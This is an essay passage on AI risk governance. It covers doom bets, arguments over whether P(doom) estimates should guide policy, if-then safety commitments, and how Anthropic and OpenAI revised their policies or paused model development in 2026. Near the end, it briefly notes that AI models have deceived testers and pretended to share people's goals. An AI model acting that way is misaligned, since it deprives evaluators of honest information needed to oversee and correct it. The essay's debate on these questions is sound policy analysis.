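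### Betting on the end of the world

Bets make people careful, but someone who bets on doom can't collect if they win. Caplan and Yudkowsky solved this problem in 2017 by having Caplan pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030.

The bet is in effect a loan that the borrower doesn't have to repay if everyone is dead. Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could otherwise have borrowed or saved at 2% above inflation, his $100 would be worth about $129 by 2030, and he would break even at a 35% chance of doom. If his alternative was 5.5%, the bet is a good deal for him at any chance of doom above zero. So we can't infer much about his beliefs from the terms without knowing his finances.

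Larger bets of this kind are also difficult because the lender needs to know that the borrower will be able to repay, and somebody who expects the world to end has little reason to save. Asking the borrower to lock the money away would protect the lender, but it would defeat the purpose for the borrower, who wants to spend the money before the world ends.

Paying up front also produces no evidence before the deadline. Until the last day of 2029, humanity's survival will only slightly favor Caplan's view over that of anyone who expected doom later. People who want evidence sooner should bet on the signs each side expects before then, as Marcus and Brundage did with their ten tasks.

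### Are these probabilities any use to governments?

Some claims can't be tested in time however well people word them, and extinction by 2100 is one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore probabilities for it. They see three ways to justify such a number to somebody who doubts it:

- **Past cases.** An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened.
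- **A reliable theory.** Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out humanity, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can calculate how often large ones occur. Nobody has such a model of how people will develop and govern AI.
- **A track record.** If a forecaster has usually been right, people may trust the forecaster's judgment without an explanation. But no record is long enough to show skill at very small probabilities.

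They support the last point with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another also knows them but never forecasts below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of telling the two apart with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with the Brier score. So a superforecaster's excellent record on elections can't show whether a 1% estimate of extinction risk should be 0.01%.

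They think the numbers are more likely to be too high than too low, because people who believe AI will change the world are the ones who become AI researchers. Some scoring rules also set an unlimited penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages forecasters to round up. They accept that the risk could be underestimated for other reasons, but set those reasons aside because they think the burden of proof should fall on people who want to restrict others' freedom.

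Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) dismissed Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as a misunderstanding of basic Bayesian reasoning. That criticism mostly misses their point, because they object to basing policy on these particular probabilities, not to assigning probabilities to unique events in principle.

A reader of the essay had a better reply: uncertainty about the risk is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know which policies raise it. Hickman makes the same point by asking "by how much?" Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why governments shouldn't also check that the policies help if the risk is high.

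People who give a P(doom), their probability of an AI catastrophe, rarely say what they assume people will do to prevent one. We can calculate the risk from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it, but AI has no such baseline because companies work on making AI obey as part of making a product anyone would buy. Two people who say 5% and 20% might only be assuming different amounts of effort. They could find out by each giving one estimate with a particular law in force and one without it.

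The argument against using the numbers is strongest when a policy depends on their exact size, but many policies don't. A researcher whose email Marcus quoted suggests first working out how high the risk must be for a given measure to be worth its cost. Suppose a testing law would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. The law is worth having if the risk is above 0.1%, so people who put the risk at 1% and 20% can both vote for it without settling their disagreement. Even the median skeptic in the adversarial collaboration, at 0.12%, would narrowly support it. The threshold for a worldwide halt to AI development would be far higher, so the quality of the estimates would matter again.

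### Deciding now what to do later

Governments and companies can also agree on what they will do if AI reaches a certain ability, without forecasting whether it will. Holden Karnofsky describes this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). His main example is an AI that could guide a malicious amateur through building a chemical or biological weapon. The developer of such a model must release it only in a form from which determined people can't extract the advice, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it, or else wait until it can do both.

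People who think such an AI is a year away can support this commitment, and so can people who think it will never exist, because they expect the commitment to require little more than some testing. Tests can't prove exactly when a model crosses the threshold, so Karnofsky recommends starting the safeguards when a model gets close.

Anthropic had adopted a policy like this in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that followed. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its stricter safeguards against weapons advice. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters, but admits that another part of the plan failed. It had hoped that everyone would see the danger when a model crossed a threshold, but found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that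 the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also ambiguous, and more powerful models are out by the time such studies finish.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, arguing that a company that stops alone falls behind less careful rivals. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason to conclude it hadn't crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have forced it to stop. They would still rather have an honest policy than a promise nobody expects Anthropic to keep.

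Others thought Anthropic had broken its word. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where Karnofsky defended the change, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The critic objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected big revisions and had written about escape clauses from the beginning, but he wished the original policy hadn't sounded so much like a unilateral promise. The evidence favors the critic, because a commitment is supposed to let outsiders predict what a company will do, and by July Anthropic had revised the new version four more times.

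In August 2026, OpenAI acted on a threshold in its own policy. It said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached the level of hacking ability that the policy calls critical (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). It paused some internal work on the model to add safeguards (The Straits Times, *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the evidence as preliminary, so the company acted before the evidence was conclusive, leaving the kind of buffer that Karnofsky recommends.

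The pause was short. By September 11, GPT-6 Astra was on the market and Sam Altman was discussing a voluntary pause that rival companies would join, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. So a company will sometimes delay a valuable product for safety, which cynics about the industry might not have predicted. But OpenAI set the standard itself and decided when its own model met it.

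Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but on November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident or concern prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. These may be good decisions, but they aren't if-then commitments, because nobody outside the company could have said beforehand what would trigger or end them.

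In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes putting the idea into law. Governments would block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This would deal with the problem of one company stopping alone, at least among companies in the same country.

It wouldn't satisfy people who think AI has already crossed the line. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers what triggers people would have written down in 2020, such as an AI that deceives people or pretends to share their goals. Its author thinks that AI has now met or nearly met every trigger on the list and that companies should stop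 until they know what to do.

A skeptic can answer that people in 2020 would have picked poor triggers, since models have deceived testers and no disaster followed. That may be so, but the skeptic should then be careful about dismissing today's triggers when AI meets them in 2028. The best protection against both kinds of hindsight is to let someone other than the company or its critics decide when a model has met a trigger. Amodei proposes evaluators who work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some.
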